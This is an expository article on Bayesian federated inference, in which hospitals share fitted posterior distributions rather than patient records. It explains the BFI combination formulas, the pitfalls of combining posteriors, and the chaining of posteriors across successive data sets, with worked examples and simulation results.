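# Sharing fitted posterior distributions instead of patient records across institutions and successive data sets

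## What hospitals send when they cannot send records

Hospitals that want to study a disease together but cannot pool their patient records can each fit the same statistical model to their own records. Each then sends out a probability distribution over the model's parameters, or a few numbers that describe the distribution. A parameter is an unknown quantity in the model, such as the complication rate of an operation or the amount by which age raises that rate. The receiver merges the distributions from several hospitals, or uses one as the starting point for analyzing its own data. Both methods aim to come as close as possible to the result of analyzing all the records together. The mathematics is not specific to medicine, so other holders of sensitive records can use the same methods.

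### Why the records stay apart

The need is greatest where each hospital sees few cases. Jonker, Pazira and Coolen (2025), in *Bayesian Federated Inference for regression models based on non-shared medical center data*, cite a common rule of thumb that a regression model should have at least ten events (such as deaths or complications) for every predictor. By that rule, a hospital with 30 recorded deaths could examine three predictors. With more, the model starts to fit noise and predicts less accurately for new patients. Rare diseases are the extreme case. *Federated learning for the pathogenicity annotation of genetic variants* reports that there are more than 6,172 of them, which together affect 4 to 5% of the population, so there are many patients overall but very few with any one diagnosis at any one clinic.

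Moving the records is slow even when nobody objects in principle. *Combining Three Cohorts of World Trade Center Rescue/Recovery Workers* reports that the project needed a legal agreement with each of 13 cancer registries, and that the legal agreements alone took two years and seven and a half months from the start of funding. University and hospital lawyers read such agreements closely because, as *Can I have your data?* explains, the institution takes on civil liability and a risk to its reputation. Access can also require fees. *Standardising Access to Sensitive Data with Machine-Actionable Access Conditions* gives the example of Statistics Netherlands, which requires accreditation and charges for the use of its secure computing environment.

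Researchers in two pilot studies for the European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that aims to ease access to health data across borders, faced long waits for data. *Genomic data sharing in research across Europe* (Royo, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes a cancer pilot in which several cohorts had only 18, 59, 70 or 128 patients, and most participants still had no data after more than two years. A Norwegian ethics committee had asked for new consent from the living patients and from relatives of the dead. *User journeys in cross-European secondary use of health data* (Forster, Garcia Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) follows a study of heart disease and stroke in Denmark, Finland, France and Norway, where researchers could expect to wait about six months for a permit and another six for the data.

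In the same study, none of the four countries let individual records leave its secure environment, but all of them let researchers export aggregated figures, with a minimum group size of between five and ten people. The alternative depends on this permission to export aggregates. A fitted model looks much more like an aggregate than a record, though whether it legally counts as an aggregate is a separate question.

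### One update, worked through

Take the complication rate of a single operation and call it θ. The prior is the set of probabilities that an analyst assigns to the possible values of θ before seeing the data at hand. The likelihood is how probable the observed data are under each value. Multiplying the two, value by value, and rescaling so that the total is one gives the posterior, the probabilities after seeing the data:

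posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

The Beta family of distributions is convenient for modeling a rate. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1) and a mean of a/(a+b). Beta(1, 1) is flat, so every rate between 0 and 1 starts out equally probable.

Hospital A starts from a Beta(1, 1) prior and sees 3 complications in 40 operations. The likelihood is proportional to θ³(1−θ)³⁷, so the posterior is Beta(4, 38), with a mean of 9.5% and a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points. Hospital A sends the numbers 4 and 38. Hospital B takes Beta(4, 38) as its prior, sees 6 complications in 60 of its own operations, and adds 6 to the first number and 54 to the second. Its posterior is Beta(10, 92), with a mean of 9.8% and a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points.

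If both hospitals had put their records in one file, an analyst would have seen 9 complications in 100 operations and updated Beta(1, 1) to Beta(10, 92). The two-step update gives exactly the same distribution.

This works because the data enter the calculation only through two totals, and totals from different data sets can be added together. Statisticians call such totals sufficient statistics because they contain everything the model can learn from the data. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) gives the general rule that in the exponential family of models, which includes the usual ones for proportions, counts and normally distributed measurements, the sufficient statistics of a data set are the sums of those of its records. With a conjugate prior, meaning one whose posterior stays in the same family, the update takes only arithmetic. Many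 models that hospitals use have no such shortcut. Logistic regression, the standard model for a yes-or-no outcome with several predictors, generally has no short, fixed list of sufficient statistics.

### What a site can send

From here on, a site is an institution that holds records and fits the model locally, and a shared summary is the set of numbers it sends instead of records. The table orders common kinds of summary roughly by how much information they can convey. The counts are for a regression with five coefficients, including the intercept.

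| Shared summary | Numbers sent | When the receiver can recover the pooled result exactly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Point estimate | 5 | Hardly ever; a simple mean or proportion, if the number of patients comes with it |
| Estimate with precision matrix | 20 | When the posterior is truly normal, as in linear regression with known noise and a normal prior |
| Sufficient statistics | 21, for linear regression | Linear regression, and simple models with conjugate priors |
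| Posterior draws | Thousands of sets of 5 | Normal posteriors; otherwise only in the limit of very many draws, with the right method |
| Approximate posterior of a neural network | Up to millions | Not in practice |
| Predictive distribution | A working model in place of coefficients | Not in general |

A point estimate alone does not show how much evidence is behind it. A complication rate of 9.5% might come from 40 operations or 4,000, and a recipient who does not know which cannot weight it properly.

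The precision matrix, which contains the second derivatives of the negative log posterior at the posterior's peak, supplies that weight. Large entries mean little uncertainty. The peak is the MAP (maximum a posteriori) estimate. The MAP estimate and the precision matrix together describe a normal distribution centered at the peak, which matches the posterior exactly if the posterior is normal and approximates it if it is lopsided. The R package that Pazira (2026) presents in *BFI* uses this method for linear, logistic and survival regression. Each hospital sends its MAP estimate, its precision matrix and the details of its prior.

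For linear regression the sufficient statistics are the Gram matrix X'X, which holds the sums of products of the covariates over patients, together with the matching sums X'y for the outcome and, if the noise level is unknown, the sum of squared outcomes. *Multiple imputation for analysis of incomplete data in distributed health data networks* gives the formula for the pooled coefficients, with k running over the sites:

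θ̂ = (Σₖ Xₖ'Xₖ)⁻¹ (Σₖ Xₖ'yₖ)

In *One-Shot Federated Ridge Regression*, Alsulaimawi (2026) proves the same kind of exact recovery for ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large coefficients, provided that the sites' covariates satisfy a coverage condition. In logistic regression, however, the curvature changes with the coefficients, so the standard fitting algorithm has to go back to every site at each step. In the linear case with known noise, the estimate and precision matrix contain the same information as the Gram matrix and X'y, and anyone who knows the prior and the noise level can convert one pair into the other. A hospital that sends the estimate and precision matrix therefore gains little protection by withholding the Gram matrix and X'y.

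Posterior draws are a list of parameter values sampled from the posterior. They can represent a skewed or two-peaked distribution, which a mean and a matrix cannot, but lists from different sites are awkward to merge. When the full posterior is normal, weighted averages of the sites' draws serve as draws from it, as *Likelihood Inflating Sampling Algorithm* (2016) notes. For other shapes, *Asymptotically Exact, Embarrassingly Parallel MCMC* (2013) offers methods that approach the right answer as the number of draws grows, and a simpler method that uses a normal approximation and stays biased. In a lymphoma study, *A federated digital twin reveals cytomegalovirus reactivation impairs CAR-T cell therapy*, each site ran four sampling chains, checked that the result looked close to normal, and sent only a mean and a precision matrix, not the draws.

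Most of this does not work for neural networks. *Bayesian Federated Inference for estimating Statistical Models based on Non-shared Multicenter Data* (Jonker, Pazira and Coolen, 2023) points out that a full precision matrix for a network with millions of weights is too large to compute and invert. Sites must therefore send something cruder. Two hospitals can also train networks that do the same job with their internal units in a different order, so averaging the weights mixes up unrelated parts. *Certified Uncertainty Propagation in One-Shot Federated Bayesian Models via Posterior Event Transport* (2026) lists ways around this, including combining the networks' predictions instead of their weights.

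The last row of the table is the predictive distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome for any patient the receiver describes. It avoids the matching problem, but averaging the hospitals' predictions does not give the same result as pooling their data. In the example above, hospital A predicts a 9.5% chance of complications for its next patient. Hospital B, working alone from a flat prior, would predict 11.3%. The plain average is 10.4%, while pooling the data gives 9.8%.

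### In parallel or in a chain

Hospital B used hospital A's posterior as its prior. This is the chain layout, in which the posterior from each data set becomes the prior for the next. In the parallel layout, every site starts from its own prior, fits the model once and sends its posterior to a coordinator, who combines them. Hospital B would then have sent Beta(7, 55), and the coordinator would have multiplied the two hospitals' posteriors to get Beta(10, 92) again. This product includes the flat prior twice, which doesn't affect the result. With any other prior, the coordinator has to remove the extra copies so that it counts only once.

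If every update is exact, the choice of layout does not affect the answer. *Equivalence Between Nested Gibbs Measures and Log-Linear Combinations of Gibbs Measures* (2026) extends this equivalence to Gibbs measures, a wider class of distributions that weight each candidate model by its loss on the data.

The parallel and chain layouts behave differently when updates are approximate. An error made at one site in a parallel scheme stays in that site's summary, whereas in a chain it passes into the next site's prior and everything after it. The parallel layout also allows a hospital that finishes late to be added without contacting the others again. The chain suits data that arrive over time, or a small hospital that wants to borrow information from a large one. Bon, Bretherton and colleagues (2023), in *Being Bayesian in the 2020s*, treat this second case as model transfer from a source with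 plenty of data to a target with too little, and warn that a source unlike the target can leave the target worse off.

This approach differs from two better-known practices, meta-analysis and federated learning. Ordinary meta-analysis combines published results, usually without the full precision matrix, while the sites here agree beforehand on the model, the coding of the variables and what each will send. Federated learning trains a shared model by exchanging model parameters or updates while records stay at their sites. It usually takes many rounds, in which the coordinator sends out a model, the sites train it and return it, and the coordinator averages the results, until the model settles. For regression models that allow for differences between sites, Tong (2025) gives a figure of 500 to 1,000 rounds for one iterative method and one round for a newer method in which each site sends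 its summary once. The number of rounds matters in hospitals because, as Jonker and colleagues observe, local medical and technical staff have to help every time an analysis runs.

### Three tests

The first test of a combined result is how close it comes to the pooled analysis, the one analysts would have run had all records been in one place. A scoping review, *Federated analytics for non-communicable disease surveillance in the European health data space*, found 37 papers on distributed regression, including survival models, and reports estimates consistently close to the pooled ones. The natural unit for measuring the gap is the pooled posterior's standard deviation. Pazira fitted a logistic model of death to 371 trauma patients split into three hospital groups. The coefficient for the coma score was −1.74 when combined and −2.00 when pooled, with a pooled standard deviation of 0.24.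 The sign is right and a clinician would draw the same broad conclusion, but the gap is more than one standard deviation, which is not negligible.

Researchers can run this test only on data that somebody was able to pool, which is not where the method is most needed. The pooled analysis can also be wrong. If the hospitals differ and the model ignores those differences, a method that matches the pooled result perfectly will reproduce the mistake.

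The second test is the gain over the local model, since a site that gains nothing has no reason to take part. *Training Together, Diagnosing Better* (Brull, Aguti and colleagues, 2025) used many-round federated learning to classify cell images from 90 patients with a rare muscle disease at two centres. On the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1, the shared model reached 0.82, against 0.75 and 0.58 for the centres' own models. The weaker centre gained far more, but the test set held only 24 images, 4 of them from that centre, so the direction of this result is more believable than its size. The study did not include a model trained on pooled data for comparison, so it provides no result on the first test.

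The third test is what a partner or an outsider can learn about a patient from the numbers sent. Pazira states that keeping records at their sites is no formal privacy guarantee, and the Beta example shows why. Anyone who knows that hospital A started from Beta(1, 1) can read 3 complications in 40 operations from its message, and 3 is below the minimum group size of the countries in the heart study. If hospital A sends Beta(4, 38) on Monday and Beta(5, 38) on Tuesday, anyone who sees both messages and knows which patient had surgery in between can tell that the operation led to a complication.

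## Combining posteriors fitted separately at several sites

In the parallel layout, each site fits the model once and a coordinator merges the results. Bayesian Federated Inference (BFI), which Jonker and colleagues designed with rare cancers in mind, is a well-developed version for regression. The coordinator only has to do two lines of matrix arithmetic. Most errors come instead from how the sites set up their fits or from using a normal distribution for a posterior that is far from normal.

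### The procedure

1. The sites agree on one model, including the units, coding and reference category of every variable. If one hospital codes women as 1 and another codes men as 1, their coefficients for sex have opposite signs and largely cancel. The sites also agree on normal priors with mean zero. The prior's precision matrix is Λₖ at site k and Λ for the combined analysis, and these may differ.
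2. Each site finds its MAP estimate θ̂ₖ and the precision matrix Âₖ at that point, and checks that the fitting routine converged.
3. Each site sends θ̂ₖ, Âₖ and Λₖ to the coordinator.
4. The coordinator combines them with the formulas derived in the next subsection.

Continuous predictors need a common scale too. A standard deviation of age spans more years at a hospital with patients of all ages than at a geriatric clinic, so coefficients "per standard deviation of age" from the two sites aren't directly comparable. Jonker and colleagues note that sites can standardize without pooling their records if each sends the coordinator its number of patients and the sum and sum of squares of each predictor, and the coordinator returns a common mean and standard deviation. A one-shot method may therefore still need a small exchange beforehand.

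Pazira documents version 3.2.0 of the R package BFI, which divides the work in the same way. Each site runs `MAP.estimation()` and the coordinator runs `bfi()`. The package can match coefficients by name if sites list them in different orders, but the coordinator cannot tell from the numbers alone whether two hospitals used the same name for different variables. The simplest protection is for one analyst to write the script and send it to every site. Sites that do not use R can call `MAP.estimation()` from Python or SAS.

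### Where the formulas come from

If patients are independent of one another, the probability of all the data is the product of the probabilities of each site's data, so the log-likelihoods add. A site's log posterior is its log-likelihood plus its log prior, up to a constant. Subtracting the log prior therefore recovers the log-likelihood, and the pooled log posterior is

log p(θ | all data) = Σₖ log pₖ(θ | Dₖ) − Σₖ log pₖ(θ) + log p(θ) + constant

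where Dₖ is the data at site k, pₖ is that site's prior and p is the prior for the combined analysis. This is exact for any model. In words, the coordinator adds up the sites' log posteriors, takes out every local prior and puts the global prior in once.

The approximation comes next. BFI replaces each site's log posterior with a quadratic that has the same peak and the same curvature there, −½(θ − θ̂ₖ)'Âₖ(θ − θ̂ₖ). A normal prior with mean zero is already quadratic, −½θ'Λθ. Everything in the sum is then quadratic in θ, and matching the squared terms and the linear terms on the two sides gives

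Â = Σₖ Âₖ + Λ − Σₖ Λₖ

θ̂ = Â⁻¹ Σₖ Âₖ θ̂ₖ

The combined precision is the sum of the local posterior precisions, plus the global prior precision, minus the local prior precisions. The combined estimate is a precision-weighted mean of the estimates that each site's data support without the local prior, together with the global prior mean of zero. The square roots of the diagonal entries of Â⁻¹ are the standard deviations of the coefficients. If the global and local priors have nonzero means μ and μₖ, the coordinator adds Λμ − Σₖ Λₖμₖ to the sum in the second formula.

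Because the weights are matrices, a hospital can have a large influence on the estimate of one coefficient and almost none on another. A site with 60 women and two men, for example, provides little information about the effect of sex, but an average weighted by the number of patients would give that site the same weight for every coefficient. The formulas assume that all sites share the same coefficients, although BFI can keep chosen ones, such as the intercept, separate for each site.

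### Counting the prior ten times

The most common error is to multiply the sites' posteriors and stop there. Suppose ten sites estimate the same coefficient, each using a prior with mean 0 and precision 4. Each site's data alone would give an estimate of 1.0 with precision 1. The posterior at each site then has precision 4 + 1 = 5 and mean (4 × 0 + 1 × 1.0)/5 = 0.2.

| | Precision | Mean | Standard deviation |
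| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product of the ten posteriors | 10 × 5 = 50 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| BFI formula | 50 + 4 − 40 = 14 | 10/14 = 0.71 | 0.27 |

The second row matches a pooled analysis, which combines data of precision 10 centred at 1.0 with a prior of precision 4 centred at 0. In the first row, the prior has a precision of 40 and outweighs the data. The 95% interval there runs from −0.08 to 0.48, so an analyst would report no clear effect, while the correct interval runs from 0.19 to 1.24.

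The error grows with the number of sites. With 100 sites, the product still has a mean of 0.20, but its standard deviation falls to 0.04. The correct posterior has a mean of 0.96 and a standard deviation of 0.10.

The coordinator has to know the local priors to subtract them. A large mistake is obvious because it gives an impossible result. If the coordinator assumed that the sites had used a prior precision of 6, and also used 6 for the global prior, the combined precision would be 50 + 6 − 60 = −4. Using 4.5 for both instead gives a combined precision of 9.5 and an estimate of 1.05, which look plausible even if the assumed prior is wrong.

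Flat local priors would remove the issue, but small sites often need an informative prior to get a stable estimate. BFI allows a stronger prior at a small site than at a large one. But the subtraction is exact only for normal posteriors. In logistic regression, the local prior also shifts the point where the site measures its curvature, and subtracting Λₖ does not undo that shift. The effect can be small. When Jonker and colleagues gave the smallest of three groups of trauma patients a prior 100 times as strong as the largest group's, the combined coefficients were about as close to the pooled ones as with equal weak priors.

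### When nothing need be lost

For linear regression with known noise, the log posterior is exactly quadratic, so BFI reproduces the pooled fit. The local priors cancel in the formulas, leaving the sum of the sites' Gram matrices.

In practice the noise variance is unknown, so the R package estimates it at each site as an extra parameter, which makes the combined fit less accurate. Pazira randomly divided simulated data on job stress among 1,000 nurses into 25 groups of 36 to 52 and compared the combined fit with the pooled one. The residual variance was 0.79 in the combined fit and 0.87 in the pooled fit. The intercept was 5.59 against 5.50, a difference of three quarters of its standard deviation in the pooled fit. The combined variance is lower mostly because fitting four coefficients to about 40 nurses in each group makes the estimated variance about 10% too low on average.

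The sites can avoid this loss by sending their sufficient statistics and patient counts instead. From these totals the coordinator can compute the exact pooled fit, including the noise variance, in one round, so there is little reason to accept the approximation for linear regression. A linear model with a random intercept for each site needs only the same totals, as long as the coordinator keeps each site's totals separate.

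Logistic regression has a lossless version too if every predictor is categorical. Each site sends a table with the number of patients for every combination of predictors and outcome, and the coordinator adds up the tables and fits the model to the total. Four yes-or-no predictors and a yes-or-no outcome need 32 counts. With many more predictors, most cells would hold one or two patients, and rules on minimum group size would forbid sending them.

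### When a quadratic is not enough

With a continuous predictor, logistic regression generally has no such table, and the approximation matters. It works well at sites with many patients because log posteriors become nearly quadratic around their peaks as data accumulate. Jonker, Pazira and Coolen (2024), in *Bayesian Federated Inference for regression models based on non-shared multicenter data sets*, prove that BFI loses no information in the limit where every site's sample grows, but this result does not cover a network of many small hospitals.

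Combining site estimates by a precision-weighted mean can give the wrong death rate. For example, two sites have 20 patients each, with one death at the first and five at the second, and both use flat priors. Logistic regression uses the log-odds of death, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are −2.94 and −1.10. The precision of a log-odds estimate is np(1 − p), so the sites report 0.95 and 3.75. The precision-weighted mean is −1.47, which corresponds to a death rate of 18.7%. The pooled data have six deaths in 40 patients, a rate of 15.0%.

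One death in 20 is fairly strong evidence against a high death rate but weak evidence about how low the rate is, so the log-likelihood falls steeply above its peak and gently below it. The quadratic falls equally fast on both sides, so it understates the first site's evidence against a rate as high as 18.7%. This probably also explains why all five combined coefficients in Pazira's fits to the trauma data are closer to zero than the pooled ones. The problem is worse for a site with no deaths, because its log-odds estimate is minus infinity unless a prior keeps it finite.

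*An Accurate and Privacy-Preserving Single-Communication Federated Inference Algorithm* (Montagnani, Coolen and Jonker, 2026) proposes two remedies. In the first, each site also sends the third derivatives of its log-likelihood, which describe how the curvature changes away from the peak. The coordinator then adds up cubic curves instead of quadratic ones and looks for the point where the slope of the total is zero. In the example, this gives a death rate of 15.6%.

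The second remedy is an extra round in which the coordinator sends the combined estimate back to the sites. Each site returns the slope and curvature of its log-likelihood at that estimate, and the coordinator uses them to take one step of Newton's method, the standard algorithm for fitting such models. This step moves the estimate from 18.7% to 15.3%. With informative priors, the sites must leave their own priors out of what they return, and the coordinator adds the global prior's slope and precision once.

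Sites must send more numbers if the method uses third derivatives. A site with five coefficients sends 20 numbers for the second-order method and 35 more for the third derivatives. With 20 coefficients, those numbers rise to 230 and 1,540.

### The trauma simulations

Montagnani and colleagues tested these variants on the same 371 trauma patients that Pazira used, predicting death from age, sex, injury severity and coma score. Jonker and colleagues explain that the records come from 12 hospitals of three types in 1984 and 1985. Montagnani and colleagues treat the three types as three hospitals, with 49, 106 and 216 patients.

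Montagnani and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations. In each one, they simulated every patient's outcome from a logistic model fitted to the real data, assigned the patients at random to groups of the original sizes, and compared each method's coefficients with those from a fit to the pooled data. In further simulations, they split the same patients into 4 to 12 sites with at least 20 patients each. The table gives the mean squared difference from the pooled coefficients. Its last row shows ODAL2, an older method in which one hospital acts as the lead center.

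| Method | 3 sites | 4 sites | 6 sites | 8 sites | 10 sites | 12 sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second order | 0.0125 | 0.0260 | 0.0612 | 0.1139 | 0.1709 | 0.2285 |
| Third order | 0.0034 | 0.0066 | 0.0252 | 0.0526 | 0.1110 | 0.1592 |
| Second order, extra round | 0.0002 | 0.0008 | 0.0034 | 0.0102 | 0.0202 | 0.0328 |
| Third order, extra round | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0003 | 0.0017 | 0.0035 | 0.0073 |
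| ODAL2 | 0.0675 to 3.0624 | 9.6503 | 9.1675 | 7.6159 | 15.7150 | 32.9060 |

After taking square roots, the typical error in a coefficient with three sites is 0.11 for the second-order method, 0.06 for the third-order method and 0.01 for the second-order method with an extra round. Pazira's pooled fit to the real outcomes has standard deviations of 0.19 to 0.40, so even the largest of these errors is tolerable. With 12 sites, the typical second-order error is 0.48, which is too large. The total number of patients is the same, so each of the 12 sites has an average of only 31 patients and, with 30% mortality, about nine deaths for estimating five coefficients.

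Using third derivatives cuts the squared error by 73% with three sites but by only 30% with 12, where the need is greatest. An extra round cuts it by 98% with three sites and 86% with 12, and needs no third derivatives. The extra round is clearly the better choice if the sites can run an analysis twice. The third-order method is for networks where a second request to every hospital would take months or never get an answer.

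Combining separately fitted posteriors affects predicted risks less than it affects coefficients. With 12 sites, the typical difference from the pooled model's prediction for a new patient is 6.7 percentage points for the second-order method, 5.2 for the third-order method, and 2.0 for the second-order method with an extra round. With four sites, the second-order method is typically within 2.0 points without the extra round.

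These conditions are favorable in that random assignment means the hospitals do not differ, but Montagnani and colleagues made the test harsher by leaving out priors, which matter most at small sites. Jonker and colleagues had earlier split the same 371 patients, with their real outcomes, into nine groups of about 40 and varied the prior. For the coma score, the typical error of the second-order method fell from 0.56 with a prior precision of 0.01 to 0.38 with 0.1 and 0.23 with 1. Part of that gain is only apparent, because a strong prior pulls both the method's estimate and the pooled estimate toward zero (the latter from −2.00 to −1.84 here), so they agree better whether or not they are closer to the truth.

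The third-order estimate uses a cubic curve, which has no highest point because it rises without limit in one direction. The coordinator therefore has to use a point where the slope is zero, which is sometimes far from the pooled estimate. Montagnani and colleagues attribute this to unlucky splits of the patients, correlated predictors and the extra flexibility of the cubic term.

They suggest using the second-order estimate whenever the third-order estimate falls outside the second-order estimate's 95% interval. This check lowers the error from 0.0034 to 0.0027 with three sites, from 0.0526 to 0.0475 with eight, and from 0.1592 to 0.1353 with 12. For six sites, they print an error of 0.0252 without the check and 0.104 with it. The 0.104 is probably a misprint, since the check should lower the error.

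### ODAL2 and the lead center

In ODAL2, the lead center fits the model to its own patients and sends the estimate to the other sites. Each site returns the slope and curvature of its log-likelihood at that estimate, and the lead center combines these with its own complete records. The method may work poorly if the lead center is small, because its estimate may be far from the pooled one, and slopes measured there poorly predict where the pooled log-likelihood peaks.

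In the simulations with three sites, the squared error of ODAL2 is 0.0675 when the largest hospital leads, 0.3861 when the middle one does and 3.0624 when the smallest does. The last figure is this large even after Montagnani and colleagues discarded the most extreme 5% of runs. In the simulations with 4 to 12 sites, the lead center had 50 patients, so the very large errors in the table are for ODAL2 with a badly chosen lead.

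The comparison is also not quite on equal terms, because ODAL2 can use the lead center's records, which should be an advantage, while BFI works with a coordinator that holds no records. In a separate simulation with artificial data, where the lead center held the vast majority of patients, ODAL2 outperformed second-order BFI, but not the third-order method or either two-round version. Two of the three authors also helped to develop BFI. A network with one dominant hospital still has good reason to consider ODAL2 or related methods. The R package pda provides several of these, including one for Poisson regression, which the BFI package lacks.

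### Survival models

Many medical studies ask how long patients live, and some patients are still alive when the study ends. Survival models deal with this by describing the hazard, which is the death rate at time t among those still alive:

hazard(t) = λ₀(t) × exp(z'β)

Here z contains the patient's characteristics, β contains their effects, and λ₀(t) is the baseline hazard. The popular Cox model estimates β without specifying λ₀. β is enough to tell whether a treatment helps, but predicting how long a patient will live also requires λ₀. In *Bayesian federated inference for survival models*, Pazira, Massa and colleagues (2025) therefore give λ₀ a formula with a few parameters and combine the posteriors for these parameters and β across sites.

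The simplest hazards, such as the Weibull and Gompertz, have two parameters and need no further coordination, but flexible ones do. A piecewise hazard is constant within each of several time intervals, and all sites must use the same intervals so that their parameters mean the same thing. In the R package, each site first reports its longest follow-up time, and the coordinator sends back the shortest of these to fix the intervals. If the log hazard is a polynomial instead, each site chooses its own degree but also sends fits for higher degrees up to an agreed maximum. The coordinator can then use the highest degree that any site chose without asking the other sites for new fits.

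Pazira and colleagues tried the method on salivary gland cancer, a rare disease with more than 20 subtypes. The four hospitals had 42, 43, 60 and 63 patients, of whom 18, 12, 39 and 28 died. The model has ten coefficients for patient and tumor characteristics, plus two parameters for a Weibull hazard, so the hospital with 12 deaths had only one per parameter. Even so, the combined risk scores scattered evenly around those from the pooled data, though the method slightly overestimated the baseline hazard. An average weighted by number of patients did worse, and the largest hospital's own model did badly. Pazira and colleagues report these comparisons as plots, so the size of the errors is hard to judge.

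In the two smallest hospitals, some tumor categories had no patients, so the corresponding coefficients were estimated at zero, the prior mean. The hospital's precision for such a coefficient comes only from the prior. BFI subtracts that precision when combining the results, so the hospital contributes nothing to the combined estimate of that coefficient. A plain weighted average includes the zero as if it were estimated from data, which pulls the combined effect toward zero.

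The R package can also estimate treatment effects from observational data. The sites do this in two rounds, first building a shared model of who receives the treatment and then using it to reweight their patients. Pazira split 2,982 breast cancer patients at random into three groups and estimated the effect of chemotherapy on recurrence or death. Combining the groups' results gave a log hazard ratio of −0.198, compared with −0.199 from the pooled data. But the package reports a standard deviation of 0.037, while a pooled standard error that allows for the weighting is 0.090. The 95% interval based on the larger figure is about two and a half times as wide as the one the package prints, and it only just excludes zero. Pazira says nobody should use the printed standard deviations from these weighted analyses for inference.

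### Combining posterior draws

A site can avoid the normal approximation by sending posterior draws. In *Federated Learning with shrinkr*, Maronge (2026) recommends this whenever the posterior's shape is in doubt. As a rule of thumb, a mean and standard error are enough if skewness is between −0.5 and 0.5 and excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, is between −1 and 1. Both are zero for a normal distribution. A simulated posterior for a variance, which cannot go below zero, had a skewness of 1.24, above the limit.

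In Maronge's main example, six hospitals estimate the effect of age on mortality, and draws and summaries give answers that agree to within 0.0001. This agreement was almost guaranteed because Maronge generated the hospitals' posteriors from normal distributions. The example also uses the draws in a model that lets the effect vary between hospitals, which is a different task from reconstructing one pooled posterior.

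Consensus Monte Carlo is the simplest method for obtaining the pooled posterior. The coordinator averages the first draw from every site, weighting each by the site's precision, then repeats this for the second draws and so on. Each of the K sites raises the prior to the power 1/K so that it is counted only once overall. For a normal prior, this means dividing its precision by K. In the ten-site example, each site would use a prior precision of 0.4 and report a mean of 0.71 with precision 1.4. Combining them gives the correct mean of 0.71 and precision of 14, without having to subtract repeated priors. However, every site has to use a weak prior, even those that need a strong one.

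Averaging draws is exact for normal posteriors but can fail badly for others. The two hospitals in the previous section had mildly skewed posteriors, Beta(4, 38) and Beta(7, 55), and averaging their draws gives a mean complication rate of 10.5% instead of the exact 9.8%. Averaging does much worse when posteriors have two peaks. If two equally precise sites both find that a parameter is close to either −2 or 2, with equal probability, the pooled posterior has the same two peaks. But half of the averaged draws combine a −2 with a 2 and land near zero, which both sites had found very unlikely.

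The alternative is to estimate each site's density from its draws and multiply the densities, as in the asymptotically exact methods published in 2013. The usual estimate centers a small bell curve on each draw and adds the curves together. This can represent any shape, but for ten sites with 1,000 draws each, the product has 10³⁰ terms, so the coordinator can only sample from them and may miss those with the most weight.

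The product also depends on regions where the sites have few draws. If two sites have normal posteriors with standard deviation 1, centered on 0 and 6, their product peaks at 3, and only one or two in 1,000 draws from either site reach that far. With many coefficients, this happens even when the sites agree. For ten equal sites and 20 coefficients, a site's draws typically lie about six of its standard deviations from the pooled peak, while draws from the pooled posterior would typically lie only about 1.4 of those standard deviations away. Fitting a normal distribution to each site's draws before multiplying avoids the problem, but then each site could just send its mean and precision matrix instead of draws.

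## Using one data set's posterior as the prior for the next

In the chain layout, where each posterior becomes the next site's prior, the posterior after data set i is

πᵢ(θ) ∝ πᵢ₋₁(θ) × Lᵢ(θ) ∝ π₀(θ) × L₁(θ) × … × Lᵢ(θ)

where π₀ is the prior at the start and Lᵢ is the likelihood of data set i. A product doesn't depend on the order of its factors, so in exact arithmetic the last site ends up with the pooled posterior whichever site went first. The starting prior enters only once, so nobody has to subtract extra copies as in the parallel layout.

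*Sequential Bayesian Data Synthesis for Mediation and Regression Analysis* (Wurpts, Miočević and MacKinnon, 2021) describes a routine for analyzing data sets in sequence. The analyst fits the first data set by any method, uses the estimates and standard errors as the prior for the second, and saves the mean and standard deviation of each new posterior to use as the prior when more data arrive. The paper demonstrates the routine on four surveys of American college students' drinking between 1993 and 2001, with 7,118 to 10,528 students each. The routine also works with only a pilot study and a main study, which are too few for a model that has to estimate how much studies differ.

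Epidemics suit the method because cases arrive week by week. *Joint estimation of the basic reproduction number and serial interval* (2026) uses each week's posterior as the next week's prior to estimate how many people one case infects and how long an infection takes to pass from one person to the next. In a simulated influenza outbreak, the early posteriors are flat over a wide region. As weeks accumulate, the posterior becomes a curve that a normal distribution would describe badly. The curve appears because the same growth can occur whether each case infects a few people quickly or many people slowly.

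### Order matters once a hand-over is approximate

In all but the simplest models, a site has to pass on an approximation of its posterior, and then the order of the sites can change the answer. Suppose the two hospitals from the previous section, which had one and five deaths among 20 patients each, form a chain. The first passes on a normal distribution for the log-odds that matches the peak and curvature of its posterior, and the second multiplies it by its own exact likelihood. The final posterior peaks at a death rate of 18.2% if the hospital with one death goes first and 15.8% if the hospital with five deaths does, compared with a pooled death rate of 15.0%.

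The second order does better because the normal distribution fits the five-death posterior fairly well, and the very lopsided one-death likelihood is never approximated. It usually makes sense to start with the site that has the most events. Running the chain again in a different order gives a rough check on the hand-over error, since the two results would agree if the updates were exact. This check requires a second fit at every site.

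### Handing over normal distributions

Passing on even a crude summary of the posterior can work well in good conditions. Brand, Ounsley and colleagues (2019), in *Cumulative Science via Bayesian Posterior Passing*, simulated sequences of 60 psychology experiments with 80 participants each. Every experiment estimated the same effect, and each analysis used a normal distribution based on the previous posterior as its prior for that effect. No information about the other parameters was passed on. The final result was almost identical to that of an analysis of all 60 data sets together, and the estimate had usually settled after 10 to 15 experiments. In 100 sequences where the true effect was zero, posterior passing gave two false positives and the pooled analysis gave one.

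The design of Brand and colleagues' simulations favoured this method. Every experiment had the same balanced groups, so passing on one parameter and dropping the rest lost almost no information. The experiments also all drew their participants from one simulated population. *Comparing Bayesian Posterior Passing with Meta-analysis* (2021) shows that this kind of chain is equivalent to a fixed-effects meta-analysis, which assumes that all studies share one true effect. Brand and colleagues' results therefore support passing posteriors on, but they aren't evidence of how a chain behaves when hospitals differ.

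Passing on several parameters as separate normal distributions carries a different risk, because it drops the correlations between them. Suppose a site estimates an intercept and an age effect, each with a standard deviation of 1 and with a correlation of −0.9. Its data determine their sum quite precisely (standard deviation 0.45) and their difference poorly (1.95). Separate normals would give both a standard deviation of 1.41. This approximation loses information about the sum, which the next site's data can replace, and adds false precision about the difference, which later updates don't remove.

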